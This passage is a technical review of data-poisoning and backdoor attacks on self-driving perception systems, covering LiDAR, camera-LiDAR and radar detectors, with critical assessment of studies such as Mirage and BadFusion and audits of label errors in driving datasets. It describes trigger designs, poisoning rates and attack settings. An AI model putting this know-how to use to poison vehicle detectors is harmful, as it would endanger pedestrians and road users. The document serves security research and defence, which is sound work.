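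In the clean-label version, the team altered only objects that already belonged to the chosen class. They rotated each object so that a normally trained network extracted features unlike those of other objects in the class, then added the trigger. The attack succeeded 47% to 83% of the time across networks and datasets, much less often than with incorrect labels.

A further test supports the explanation that the network relied more on the trigger when tables were harder to recognise by shape. When Li and colleagues added the trigger to tables without rotating them, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on one dataset. Random rotations raised this to 40%, and rotations chosen to confuse the network raised it to 54%.

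The 24% success rate may be partly an artefact of the paper's formula, which measures the share of all test objects that the network classifies as tables once they carry the trigger. If the team applied the formula literally, real tables count as successes too. They make up about a tenth of that dataset, so a network with no backdoor would then score around 10%.

The clean-label attack also needed many poisoned samples. Li and colleagues altered half of the objects in the chosen class, though this was less than 5% of the whole dataset. The attack succeeded 23% of the time when the chosen class was bathtubs, which made up under 3% of the objects, and 65% of the time when it was chairs, which made up 22%. Moving the trigger around at random reduced success to as little as 20%.

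Detectors have a harder task than these classifiers because they must also estimate each object's location, size and orientation. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) notes that most backdoor studies on point clouds leave these out. A street scan also contains many objects, most of them without a trigger.

### Billboards beside traffic lights

The attacker in Li and colleagues' study still edits files. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) asked whether someone could instead poison a self-driving car from the street by changing what the car records. They tested a neural network that reads traffic lights from camera images, so their results do not directly apply to LiDAR or 3D bounding boxes.

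In this scenario, a developer has trained the network in one town and retrains it in a second town where the traffic lights look different. Human labellers correctly record the colour of each light. The attacker controls electronic billboards near some of the lights and shows a different picture for red, yellow and green, so each picture predicts a colour. After the developer deploys the cars, the attacker rearranges the pictures so that each one appears with the wrong colour.

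The team ran this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a town with 37 traffic lights. Billboards at 3 lights reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 77%. Billboards at 9 lights reduced it to 64%, and billboards at all 37 reduced it to 34%. The attack was somewhat weaker when the billboards stood at different lights in the test than in training, with an accuracy of 85% for 3 lights and 73% for 9.

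As a control, Patel and colleagues retrained the network without the attacker's picture code and tested it with the billboards in place. It scored 98%, so the billboards alone did not lower accuracy, and the loss came from the training data.

A network that relied only on the billboards would have got every light wrong after the switch. The 34% shows that the network still read the lights themselves part of the time, even with every light poisoned. It probably relied on the billboards as much as it did because, like the classifiers with the turned tables, it had many errors left to correct. Its accuracy in the second town was only 66% before retraining.

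### Mirage

In June 2026, Parsons and Li's Mirage extended clean-label poisoning to ordinary LiDAR detectors. The attacker tries to make the detector report a pedestrian or cyclist as a car whenever that person carries the trigger.

Li and colleagues made the training objects harder to recognise, whereas Parsons and Li leave the cars unchanged and design the trigger. They train a surrogate detector on nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI. They then freeze it and use software to adjust the positions of a cluster of points until the surrogate detects a car wherever the cluster is placed. The cluster doesn't look like a car to a person, but it contains local patterns that lead the surrogate to detect one.

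Next they insert the cluster at one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training frames, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They leave every box and class label unchanged. They then fine-tune a trained PointPillars detector on this set and test it on 100 frames with the trigger on a pedestrian and 100 with the trigger on a cyclist.

An attack counts as a full success if the detector misses the person and reports a car within 3 m of the trigger. Real cars do not count. If it misses the person and reports no car, Parsons and Li record a disappearance. For comparison, they trained a second detector on frames with an unoptimised trigger, a cluster of the same size with the same number of points, but with those points in random positions.

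| Person and trigger | Reported as a car | Lost, no car reported | Total disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, unoptimised trigger | 29% | 71% | 100% |
| Pedestrian, Mirage trigger | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| Cyclist, unoptimised trigger | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Cyclist, Mirage trigger | 83% | 15% | 98% |

On average, the Mirage trigger made the detectors label 73% of these people as cars, compared with 42% for the unoptimised trigger. With 200 test cases for each trigger, the usual margin of error on that 31-point difference is about 9 points, so the choice of test frames is unlikely to explain it. The margin does not cover differences between training runs, and Parsons and Li trained each detector only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change with another random seed.

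The optimised trigger mainly changes the kind of failure. Mistaking a person for a car may be safer than missing them entirely, since the planner would still avoid the supposed car, even if it predicted the person's movement badly. The crude cluster of random points, which made 58% of people go undetected, is therefore arguably the more dangerous trigger.

### The missing control

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a clean-label attacker had to alter half the examples in a class to succeed about half the time, whereas Mirage needed 16 frames. A detector that has finished training already recognises most cars with high confidence, so 16 correctly labelled cars should change it very little. Either the Mirage trigger is remarkably easy to learn, or much of the effect does not come from poisoning.

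Parsons and Li do not report a clean-model control. This omission matters more for their attack than for most, because they designed the trigger to make a surrogate trained on clean data report a car. A trigger that works on one clean detector may well work on another, in which case an attacker could skip the poisoning and simply put the object on the road. The comparison with an unoptimised trigger also used a poisoned detector, so it measures the effect of the trigger's design but not the effect of the 16 frames.

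The total rate of disruption suggests that the trigger object itself, rather than the poisoning, caused the disruption. The unoptimised trigger disrupted every test case. Parsons and Li also tested 360 combinations of poisoning rate, trigger size and point density. Total disruption varied little as the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% (3 frames) to 15% (489 frames). If training on poisoned frames made the detector miss pedestrians, 489 frames should work much better than 3. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, success rose steeply with the poisoning rate.

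The trigger's shape mattered far more. At a fixed rate of 2%, the ball-shaped cluster disrupted 97% of cases, while a cluster with the proportions of a car and the same number of points disrupted 44%. A dense ball of extra points plausibly obscures the few dozen points that a LiDAR returns from a person, and any detector might struggle with that.

Poisoning may still explain part of the 73%. The share of people reported as cars rose with the poisoning rate, and the best combinations reached 83% at rates of 5% and 12%. Plausibly, the object makes the detector miss the person, and the training data affects whether it reports a car instead. But the evidence even for this is thin, because each combination had only one training run and most of the effect was already present at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

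The lack of a clean-model control also makes the attack's side effects harder to explain. Further training on the poisoned frames lowered the detector's mAP on ordinary scans from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra training, because the detector with the unoptimised trigger dropped even more. They are probably right, since 16 frames are unlikely to do that much damage, but both detectors trained on altered frames, so the comparison can't rule out the poisoning as a cause. Running the same extra training on 3,260 clean frames would have tested their explanation and provided the missing control.

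The 73% also depends on generous scoring, because Parsons and Li count every car that the detector reports with a confidence of at least 0.1, which is low enough to let in many false alarms. They note that a higher threshold moves cases from "reported as a car" to "lost". A person counts as lost if no box reaches an IoU of 0.5, so some of the "lost" people may still have a slightly misplaced box. Parsons and Li also do not report how many of these people the detector found before the trigger was added.

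The combination of settings behind the main result was also far from typical. Across the 360 combinations, the median share of people reported as cars was between 17% and 33%, depending on trigger density, and a slightly smaller trigger was much less effective. Parsons and Li chose this combination because it needed little poison, but they did so after seeing results on the same validation scans.

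### What the inserted points leave out

Parsons and Li have not built or tested a physical trigger, and several features of the digital one would be hard to reproduce. Their software adds the cluster to a scan without removing the points that a solid object would block. The cluster has the same number of points whether the person is near or far. Its points also occupy the same space as the person's body.

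The points' brightness is also a concern because the software assigns it at random and then keeps it fixed, and the MOBA experiments showed that PointPillars can be sensitive to brightness.

Parsons and Li argue that a physical version of the trigger is feasible and illustrate a device that someone could build. That device is much smaller than the trigger that produced the 73% result, and in their tests small triggers mostly made the detector miss people and seldom made it label them as cars.

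The experiment also gives the attacker an advantage that would be hard to get in practice. The 16 poisoned frames came from the set of scans that Parsons and Li had used to design the trigger. A real attacker would have to finish the object before the car drove past and recorded the scans.

### Why the attack was weaker on SECOND

Parsons and Li repeated the attack on SECOND, a LiDAR detector that divides space into voxels. The trigger made SECOND classify 47.5% of people as cars, compared with 73% for PointPillars. The success rate was lower even though they favoured the attack by raising the poisoning rate to 10%, 20 times the rate on PointPillars, and using a larger trigger with more points.

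The SECOND test also used looser scoring than the PointPillars test. A car could be up to 5 m from the trigger instead of 3 m, and a pedestrian counted as lost if no box reached an IoU of 0.6 instead of 0.5. For example, if the box for a 0.6 m wide pedestrian shifts 18 cm sideways, its IoU is 0.54, so the pedestrian would count as lost in the SECOND test but as detected in the PointPillars test.

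On SECOND, the random cluster was more effective than the optimised Mirage trigger. It made the detector label 56.5% of people as cars and disrupted 84% of cases in total, compared with 74.5% for Mirage. Mirage did better only when Parsons and Li counted just the cars detected with a confidence of at least 0.5, where it scored 25.5% and the random cluster 8%. Optimising the trigger thus made SECOND more confident about the false cars. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack still worked about a quarter of the time when low-confidence boxes were ignored.

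Parsons and Li attribute the difference to how the two detectors process height. PointPillars keeps only one set of features per pillar, so a dense cluster can have a strong influence whatever its vertical shape. SECOND keeps vertical structure for several steps, and the cluster lacks the vertical structure of a car. This explanation is plausible and suggests that the choice of detector affects a car's exposure to this kind of trigger. But the poisoning rate, trigger and scoring also changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

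### Poisoned features from another vehicle

Self-driving cars can extend their view by exchanging data with nearby vehicles, which researchers call collaborative perception. *DATA* (Tian, 2025) describes a common design in which vehicles send each other features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes before it produces boxes. This gives a good balance between accuracy and the amount of data sent. But vehicles have different LiDARs mounted at different heights, so their features differ, and a detector trained on one mix of vehicles may do badly with another.

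Wei, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPEFT* that collecting training data for every possible mix would be too expensive. Developers can instead adapt a trained model to the data it receives after deployment, which is called domain adaptation. This adaptation gives an attacker a second chance to influence the model after the original training.

Chen, Du and colleagues exploited this weakness in BadMDA, presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2025. As Parsons and Li describe it, the attacker is one of the vehicles in the network. During adaptation, it sends the victim crafted features that plant a backdoor, which makes objects disappear from the victim's detections. The attacker doesn't edit the victim's scans or labels.

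Checking labels would not help much against such an attack, since models are often adapted using unlabeled data. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* reports a similar weakness outside driving. In its experiments, poisoned unlabeled data planted backdoors with a high success rate, while the adapted models performed normally on clean samples.

BadMDA's attacker needs to know a lot about the victim's system, including its network architecture and intermediate features. Parsons and Li consider this unrealistic for mainstream self-driving cars. It is more realistic when vehicles exchange features, because they need compatible networks and so each participant already has some of that knowledge. There is no obvious way to use the attack against a car that relies only on its own sensors.

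Such an attacker also has the simpler option of sending a neighbouring vehicle harmful data as they drive, which *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) notes can easily degrade that vehicle's detection. Poisoning is worth the extra effort mainly if the attacker wants the fault to remain after the two vehicles lose contact.

### What each attacker must control

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of security and testing, found no reports of poisoning incidents involving self-driving cars in the media or earlier research. Any ranking of these attacks by realism is therefore based on what an attacker would need to carry out each one.

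| Attack | What the attacker must control before or during training | Labels | What the attacker must know or have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Scans in a contributed dataset | Falsified in the main version | The detector's architecture |
| BadLiDet | Points in the raw scans | Falsified | No particular detector |
| MOBA | Scans in a public dataset | Falsified | The wavelength of the car's laser |
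| PointBA, clean-label version | Half the objects of one class | Correct | A network trained on the clean data |
| Bait and Switch | Billboards near traffic lights | Correct | The places where the cars collect data |
| Mirage, as tested | 16 scan files | Correct | A surrogate detector and scans of cars |
| BadMDA | Features sent to another vehicle | Not altered | The victim's architecture and intermediate features |

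Parsons and Li claim that Mirage assumes the weakest attacker in any published backdoor study on LiDAR detectors, but their threat model and conclusion describe different attackers. In the threat model, the attacker inserts altered samples into the training set, for example by compromising data collection or a third party's dataset. In the conclusion, the attacker cannot submit samples and can only place an object where a recording car will pass. The experiment matches the threat model, since the software edited the scan files directly.

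The attacker in the threat model is still realistic. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists interception of the data pipeline during collection among the ways to poison a vision system. An attacker who alters scans after recording but before labelling cannot falsify the labels, so only a clean-label attack is possible. A digital trigger is good enough for the training stage of this attack.

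Poisoning is harder for an attacker in the street. Poisoning 0.5% of a dataset the size of nuScenes, which has 40,000 labelled frames, would take 200 frames. Each 20-second scene has about 40 labelled frames, so the trigger would have to stay in view throughout five scenes or appear briefly in many more. The attacker also cannot control which recordings the developer keeps. In a carmaker's dataset of millions of frames, the trigger would be diluted further unless the attacker put it on many vehicles.

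*Bait and Switch* is better evidence of what an attacker in the street could do, because the poison came from objects in the scene and the study used a clean model as a control. But the attacker had to synchronize several billboards with the traffic lights during data collection and again after deployment. The simulated town had only 37 lights, and the developer retrained on that town alone. Data from other towns without the billboards would probably weaken the false association.

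Researchers also disagree about LiDAR triggers in general. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi and colleagues called them easy to detect and impractical in the real world, and put their own trigger in the camera image. In *MOBA*, the same group later tested a LiDAR trigger outdoors, with some success.

The last step may be the hardest for Mirage, because an attacker who wants a detector to misreport a particular pedestrian or cyclist has to get that person to carry the trigger in traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker can leave an object on a parked car.

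## Poisoning experiments on detectors that combine camera and LiDAR

Researchers often recommend adding a second sensor because a camera might find a car that a poisoned LiDAR detector misses. In their review of 48 attack studies, Khan and colleagues count 16 that propose defences based on sensor fusion, usually without evidence that the fusion software would withstand the attack. Only seven of the 48 studies attack a fused system. Three of the 48 poison training data, and each targets a single sensor.

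*BadFusion*, which Chaturvedi and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2024, appears to be the only published study devoted to poisoning detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data, although the same group later tried MOBA on one such detector. The review's table does not include *BadFusion*. Most of the other evidence comes from run-time attacks, which show how a combined detector responds when the data from one sensor is wrong.

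### How the sensors share information

The fused detectors in BadFusion attach camera features to individual LiDAR points. Suppose a point lies *X* metres to the right of the camera, *Y* metres below it and *Z* metres ahead. The software calculates which pixel shows that spot:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + u_0, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + v_0$$

Here *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels and (*u*₀, *v*₀) is the centre of the image. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead appears 70 pixels right of the centre. The detector pairs the point with the image features at that location. Parts of the image without a point contribute little or nothing.

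Other detectors combine the sensors in a shared bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the scene from above. The network estimates how far away each part of the image is and places that part's features in the matching cells of the grid. The LiDAR features fill a second grid with the same layout. The detector stacks the two grids, and one network predicts boxes from them. LiDAR points no longer determine which image features are used, so nearly the whole image can affect the output.

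In late fusion, the software compares boxes from separate camera and LiDAR detectors, so it needs a rule for when they disagree. If it accepts a box from either detector, corrupting one detector cannot hide a car, but the self-driving car also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it requires both detectors to agree, corrupting either one can hide a car.

### Why ordinary image triggers fail

The attacker in BadFusion changes only the camera images and labels, not the LiDAR scans. The attacker does not know the detector's architecture or take part in training.

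Backdoors designed for image detectors often work poorly here because only part of the trigger survives projection, and a different part in each frame. Even when Chaturvedi and colleagues designed a trigger with this in mind, usually only 11% to 16% of its pixels coincided with a LiDAR point. With the camera described above, a point 20 m away has to shift by only 3 cm to land on the next pixel. If the trigger is a detailed, colourful pattern, the detector therefore receives a different sample of it each time and has trouble connecting it with the false label. (The pixel count is only a rough guide, because each image feature summarises an area larger than one pixel.)

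The team addressed this by placing the trigger where more of it would survive and making it simple enough that any surviving part would look much the same. During training, the attacker can tell from the LiDAR scans which pixels will survive. On the road, the attacker has no access to the victim's scan, so the team trained a separate network to estimate the surviving pixels from the picture alone. Using this estimate instead of the scan lowered the attack's success rate by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

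### The BadFusion results

Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of the KITTI training frames and shrank the labelled boxes in them by 75%. They tested three detectors on cars in KITTI's easy category. They also tried three older image-based attacks (OptimizedTrigger, BadDet and UntarOD) with the same poisoning rate and trigger size.

| Detector | mAP on ordinary frames, clean training | mAP on ordinary frames, poisoned training | mAP on frames with the trigger | BadFusion success | Success of the older attacks |
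|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 93.8% | 88.7% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 39% to 49% |
| Focals Conv-F | 94.8% | 95.1% | 28.0% | 90.5% | 5% to 8% |
| EPNet | 94.4% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 92.4% | 6%, 92% and 95% |

Fusion blocked the older attacks almost completely on Focals Conv-F. The 39% to 49% figures for MVX-Net are misleading because those detectors shrank boxes whether or not the trigger was present. Their mAP on ordinary frames also fell to between 19% and 65%, so a developer would be unlikely to release them.

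EPNet offered much less protection, and two of the older attacks worked about as well against it as BadFusion. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to the way EPNet blends the image features around each projected point, which lets a trigger affect the detector even when no point lands directly on it. If they are right, the protection on the other two detectors is a side effect of sampling the image sparsely, and an engineer could accidentally remove it while improving the detector's accuracy.

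After the BadFusion attack, Focals Conv-F and EPNet kept their normal mAP on ordinary frames, but MVX-Net's fell by 5 points, which a developer might notice. MVX-Net's image network was frozen during training, so the detector must have learned the backdoor mostly in later layers. Starting from a trusted image network and freezing it would therefore not have prevented the attack.

The fall in mAP is better evidence than the success rate, which the paper defines loosely as "the ratio of bounding box sizes decreased". A box with a quarter of the true volume has an IoU of at most 0.25, so it would count as a miss on KITTI. Average precision can't be much higher than the share of cars that the detector finds. The mAP of 28% on Focals Conv-F therefore suggests that at least a quarter of the boxes still fitted well, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 90.5%. Either the success rate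 includes boxes that shrank only a little, or many cars in the test had no trigger.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also tried to make cars disappear from MVX-Net's output. They moved the labelled boxes to half or double the car's distance instead of deleting them. They argue that deletion is ineffective because a missing box adds nothing to the training loss. Their argument is doubtful, since detectors also learn from areas without a box, and Zhang and colleagues hid 92% of vehicles by deleting labels.

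Moving the boxes closer gave a success rate of 95% and moving them farther away gave 90%, but mAP was lower in the second case, at 7% compared with 19%. The paper doesn't report whether the detector placed the car at the false distance. A planner would treat a car at the wrong distance very differently from an empty road, braking too early if the car was reported at half its true distance and too late if it was reported at double.

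### How far the results carry over to a road

Chaturvedi and colleagues did not test the trigger on a detector trained on clean data, but results from the older attacks on Focals Conv-F partly make up for this. The detectors in those attacks learned almost nothing from the poison, and their mAP stayed at 93% to 95% when the image contained a trigger of the same size. A small patch in the image therefore probably does little harm by itself, and most of BadFusion's effect very likely comes from training on poisoned data.

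The team describes a sticker on a car as the physical form of the trigger but tested only digital ones. Their software chose a new position for the trigger in each image and made it the same size in pixels on every car. A real sticker stays in one place on the car and looks smaller from farther away. Its appearance also changes with the light, which the tests did not include. When the team used a pattern closer to an everyday car sticker, the attack's success rate on MVX-Net fell from 95% to 80%.

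Other small changes had large effects. Raising the poisoning rate from 15% to 20% lowered success to 92%, and a larger trigger at the original rate succeeded only 62% of the time. With the amount of poison fixed, success ranged from 61% to 95% depending on which frames the team poisoned. The team attributes this to how consistently the trigger survives projection, but reports no repeated training runs, so chance may also contribute. An attacker who cannot choose which frames to poison, or test the result, should expect a lower success rate than the headline figures.

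The backdoor can also affect the wrong vehicle. If the trigger appears where two vehicles overlap in the camera image, the detector may shrink or omit the other vehicle's bounding box instead of the target's.

Three general-purpose defences barely weakened the attack on MVX-Net. Its success rate was 94.9% with random noise added to the images, 95.0% with JPEG compression, and 93.1% after the team trained the detector with a strong penalty on large weights and then fine-tuned it. Noise and compression mainly damage fine detail, which this trigger doesn't rely on. None of the three defences checks whether the camera and LiDAR data agree.

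### Corrupting the camera alone on the road

BadFusion does not show whether LiDAR data can correct for misleading camera images when a detector is trained on clean data. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested this without poisoning any training data, using printed-style patches that appear only in the camera images. The attacker knows the whole model and designs the patch to lower the model's confidence scores. The tests used 375 nuScenes frames, six camera-LiDAR detectors and BEVFormer, a camera-only detector that builds a bird's-eye view from several cameras.

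A patch on the target object cut the fused detectors' average confidence in that object from 0.73 to 0.16, below the 0.3 needed for a valid detection, but barely affected the detection of other objects. Confidence in the target fell by 69% to 89% on the fused detectors and by 90% on the camera-only BEVFormer, so a clean LiDAR scan of the object helped somewhat but did not prevent the missed detection.

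A patch on the road lowered the mAP of BEVFusion-PKU from 0.82 to 0.35 and that of BEVFusion-MIT from 0.89 to 0.55, but hardly affected the other five detectors. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the two detectors' image networks rather than to the bird's-eye-view grid in which both combine the sensors. Both image networks were transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, which works on small neighbourhoods, the sensitive regions shrank back towards the objects. They tested this change on only that detector and did not report repeating the full attack on it.

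This weakness is hard to predict from how much the camera normally improves detection. In published benchmark results, BEVFusion-PKU has an mAP of 0.65 with LiDAR alone and 0.68 with both sensors, so the camera adds about 3 points. Corrupting the camera input lowered mAP by 47 points on the test scenes. Random noise in the images also did less damage than random noise in the LiDAR data, so a developer who tested only with random noise would conclude that the camera hardly matters.

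The team also photographed three people on a closed road, with and without a printed patch, and put the photographs into 30 nuScenes frames. The original LiDAR data still showed pedestrians in similar positions, but average confidence fell from 0.67 without the patch to 0.22 with it. This was a partial physical test because the camera and LiDAR data came from different places and no car was driving. In a separate test, a road patch had almost no effect from 10 m away.

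### How training can favour one sensor

Cheng and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how an error in one sensor spreads. Suppose a fused feature *c* is a weighted sum of camera features *a* and LiDAR features *b*. If an attacker changes one camera feature by Δ, the fused feature becomes

$$c' = \sum_j w_j a_j + \sum_k v_k b_k + w_1\Delta = c + w_1\Delta$$

The LiDAR terms are still correct, but no other term in the sum cancels the error. The size of the error depends on *w*₁, the weight the network learned for that camera feature. A run-time attacker can't change this weight and has to find a large enough Δ, which is why Cheng and colleagues' attacker needs to know the model.

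Poisoning can change how much weight a detector gives each sensor. If a small mark in the image predicts the false label and nothing in the point cloud does, training lowers the loss by making the detector rely on the mark. A detector that normally gets most of its accuracy from LiDAR can therefore learn to follow the camera whenever the mark is present. This means that a detector that withstands run-time attacks on one sensor may still be vulnerable to poisoning through that sensor. BadFusion's results fit this explanation, though Chaturvedi and colleagues did not measure the sensor weights.

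Late fusion should interrupt this process. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger in 15% of the images of cars and deletes those cars' boxes, and the developer trains both detectors with the same labels. The camera detector can learn the trigger, but nothing in the LiDAR data distinguishes the affected cars, so the missing boxes act as random errors when the LiDAR detector is trained. With the plain logarithmic loss, the LiDAR detector would give all cars a confidence of about 0.85, which is still high enough to report them.

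BadFusion only partly supports this reasoning. Focals Conv-F did not learn false labels that were not tied to a trigger, which matches the calculation, but such labels made MVX-Net's accuracy collapse. A LiDAR detector that reacted like MVX-Net would also fail to detect the car, although the developer would probably notice the loss of accuracy before release.

Separate detectors also help less if both sensors can pick up the trigger. The bulky object in Zhang and colleagues' road tests was visible to both cameras and LiDAR, so one object could in principle activate a backdoor in each detector. Khan and colleagues also describe run-time attacks that deceive several sensors at once. They simulated one by adding matching pedestrian-like data to the image and the point cloud.

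If only one detector fails, the software still has to choose which detector's output to use. Cheng and colleagues note that a monitor can flag the disagreement without identifying which sensor is right. They suggest that an earlier LiDAR-only attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software, which uses late fusion, succeeded because Apollo gave more weight to LiDAR.

### Bird's-eye-view and camera-only models

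As of October 2026, there appears to be no published poisoning experiment on a bird's-eye-view detector, with or without LiDAR. Research on run-time attacks against these detectors is more advanced. For example, *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) attacks the shared features that such models build from several cameras. *SABER* (2025) notes that early studies found that bird's-eye-view features and using several frames generally made camera detectors more robust to changes in the 2D image. Later attacks used whole objects that look consistent from different angles.

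It is hard to predict whether poisoning would work better or worse on a detector with a bird's-eye-view grid than on Focals Conv-F. The grid lacks the sparse sampling that weakened ordinary triggers on Focals Conv-F, so those triggers might work better on it. But the network has to estimate depth before it places the trigger's features on the grid, and errors in that estimate would put them in different cells from frame to frame.

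The closest poisoning studies target other camera-based models that a car might use. In *BadDepth* (2025), the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset for monocular depth estimation, in which a network estimates distance from a single image. The attacker wants to make a marked vehicle vanish from the depth map while the rest of the map stays normal. A detector or planner that relies on the map could then treat the space it occupies as free.

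*ShrinkBox* (2025) describes an attack that makes a 2D detector shrink its boxes, which misleads collision-avoidance software that estimates distance from box height. For a car of known height, the estimated distance is inversely proportional to the height of the box. If a car ahead is 20 m away and its box is 40% too short, the estimate is 20 / 0.6, or about 33 m, and the self-driving car may brake too late. A box that is too small matters more in a camera-only system than in one with LiDAR, which can still get the distance roughly right.

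*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that when a model uses several cameras, a trigger learned from one camera partly works in another, probably because the cameras share features. Triggers learned in the front view transferred best, while one learned in the back view rarely worked in the front. The model tested answers questions about driving scenes and doesn't output 3D boxes, but bird's-eye-view detectors may have the same weakness because they also commonly process all their cameras with one image network.

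*BadDreamer* (2026) poisons a small share of the video clips used to fine-tune a world model, which predicts how a driving scene will develop. When the trigger appears, the model predicts a clear road, and the planning software doesn't steer around the hazard. The attack doesn't change the labels for the car's actions. A world model learns from the later frames of each clip, so these frames act as its labels, and checking the human annotations would not reveal the poisoning.

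### Radar

Research on radar security deals almost entirely with run-time attacks. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) sorts attacks on automotive radar into spoofing and jamming, which drowns out the signal. There appears to be no published study of a poisoned automotive radar detector.

The closest evidence on fusion comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They corrupted the data from one sensor at a time in five models trained on clean data, two of which detect objects in 3D. Moderate blur and lens distortion in the camera images severely damaged detection, while corrupted radar data had little effect.

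Zhou and colleagues explain that these models get most of their information from dense camera features. The models also filter the sparse radar points, match them to objects in the image and give unreliable ones less weight. Radar therefore has little effect, which limits the harm from false radar points but also means that correct ones cannot make up for a bad image.

The detectors' low reliance on radar suggests that an attacker would do better to poison the camera images than the radar data. This evidence is indirect, however, because the detectors were trained on clean data, and training on poisoned data could increase their reliance on radar.

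Some detectors are designed to keep working when a sensor fails. *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) gives the example of Rad-SegNet, which processes camera and radar data independently so that it can continue with radar alone when the camera images deteriorate. This helps more with fog or a dirty lens than with a backdoor, because a backdoor's trigger leaves the rest of the image sharp and the software may keep relying on the camera.

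### Which designs researchers have tested

The table lists the detectors in these experiments by how they combine their sensors. The poisoning tests come from BadFusion and MOBA. The run-time tests come from Cheng and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues, except for the earlier attack on Apollo.

| Design | Poisoning tests | Run-time tests |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features attached to LiDAR points | MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F, EPNet | PointAugmenting |
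| Shared 3D blocks (voxels) | None | UVTR |
| Shared bird's-eye-view grid | None | BEVFusion-MIT, BEVFusion-PKU |
| Transformer that learns how to match the sensors | None | TransFusion, DeepInteraction |
| Late fusion of camera and LiDAR boxes | None | Apollo, through LiDAR |
| Several cameras, no LiDAR | None | BEVFormer |
| Camera and radar | None | RADIANT, CRN |

All the poisoning tests fall in the first row, and all used KITTI, whose cameras face only forward. MVX-Net is the only fused detector that researchers have poisoned through either sensor. BadFusion poisoned it through the camera, and Chaturvedi and colleagues later did so through the LiDAR in their work on MOBA.

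Late fusion is the most important gap in this research for cars on the road. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the publicly available driving systems Apollo and Autoware used it, and it also has the best theoretical case for resisting a trigger that only one sensor can detect. Researchers could test it without a real car by training separate camera and LiDAR detectors on BadFusion's poisoned frames and counting how often at least one of them still finds the marked car.

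## Studies of accidental errors in training data

Driving datasets contain many accidental labeling errors, but poisoning experiments usually start from a public dataset such as KITTI and treat its original labels as correct. Accidental errors let researchers study how false labels affect a detector without an attack, and they make planted errors harder to find.

### Objects that the annotators missed

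In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), Kang, Arechiga and colleagues looked for missing labels in the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and an internal dataset from their research organisation. Commercial labelling companies had drawn the 3D boxes in both.

Their tool, Fixy, relies on a LiDAR detector that proposes its own boxes. Software links boxes that overlap from one frame to the next into a track, then discards every track that contains a human label. It ranks the remaining tracks by how plausible they are, judging by the sizes and speeds of objects that people have already labelled. A track's score is

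$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where each *p* is the likelihood of one measurement, such as the box's volume in one frame. In one worked example, a missing truck has volumes with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 in two frames and a speed with a likelihood of 0.21, so its score is −1.17. A box that keeps changing size scores lower, because it is more likely to be the detector's mistake.

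The team manually searched the 46 Lyft validation scenes and found errors in 32 of them, too many to count box by box. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 m of the recording car. The team also checked one 15-second internal scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labelling company had missed. Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten tracks per class. Fixy also found a motorcycle in the internal data that the organisation's own auditors had missed. The motorcycle was close to the car but in view for less than a second.

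On the Lyft scenes, 69% of Fixy's top ten tracks were real omissions, compared with 39% for the better of two rankings based on a hand-written rule. However, Kang and colleagues calculated precision only for the 32 scenes in which they had found errors. If Fixy also listed ten tracks in each of the other 14, its precision over all 46 scenes would be about 48%.

### KITTI and nuScenes

When a detector draws a box where the dataset has none, the benchmark counts a false alarm, but sometimes the detector is right and the label is missing. Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023), in *LMD*, used this to audit KITTI and nuScenes. They trained a small model to estimate how well each detected box fits a real object, based on features such as the number of laser points inside it. Then they reviewed by hand the 100 apparent false alarms with the highest estimates, and did the same for 100 ranked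 by the detector's own confidence and 100 chosen at random. The table gives the number of label errors in each hundred:

| Dataset and detector | Ranked by the new model | Ranked by confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, CenterPoint | 97 | 71 | 27 |
| KITTI, PointPillars | 92 | 78 | 20 |
| nuScenes, CenterPoint | 43 | 6 | 3 |
| nuScenes, PointPillars | 28 | 27 | 2 |

The team counted unclear cases as correct labels, so the true numbers may be higher. The last column gives the error rate among apparent false alarms, not across the whole dataset. If a fifth or more of a detector's "false alarms" on KITTI are labeling errors, its KITTI score understates its precision.

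The largest recent audit covers KITTI's camera images and their 2D boxes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every possible object in all 7,481 training images, draw a box around each one and vote on its class, with at least 11 votes per object. The number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* describes a smaller 2026 check of 97 KITTI images, in which the number of boxes rose from 566 to 955.

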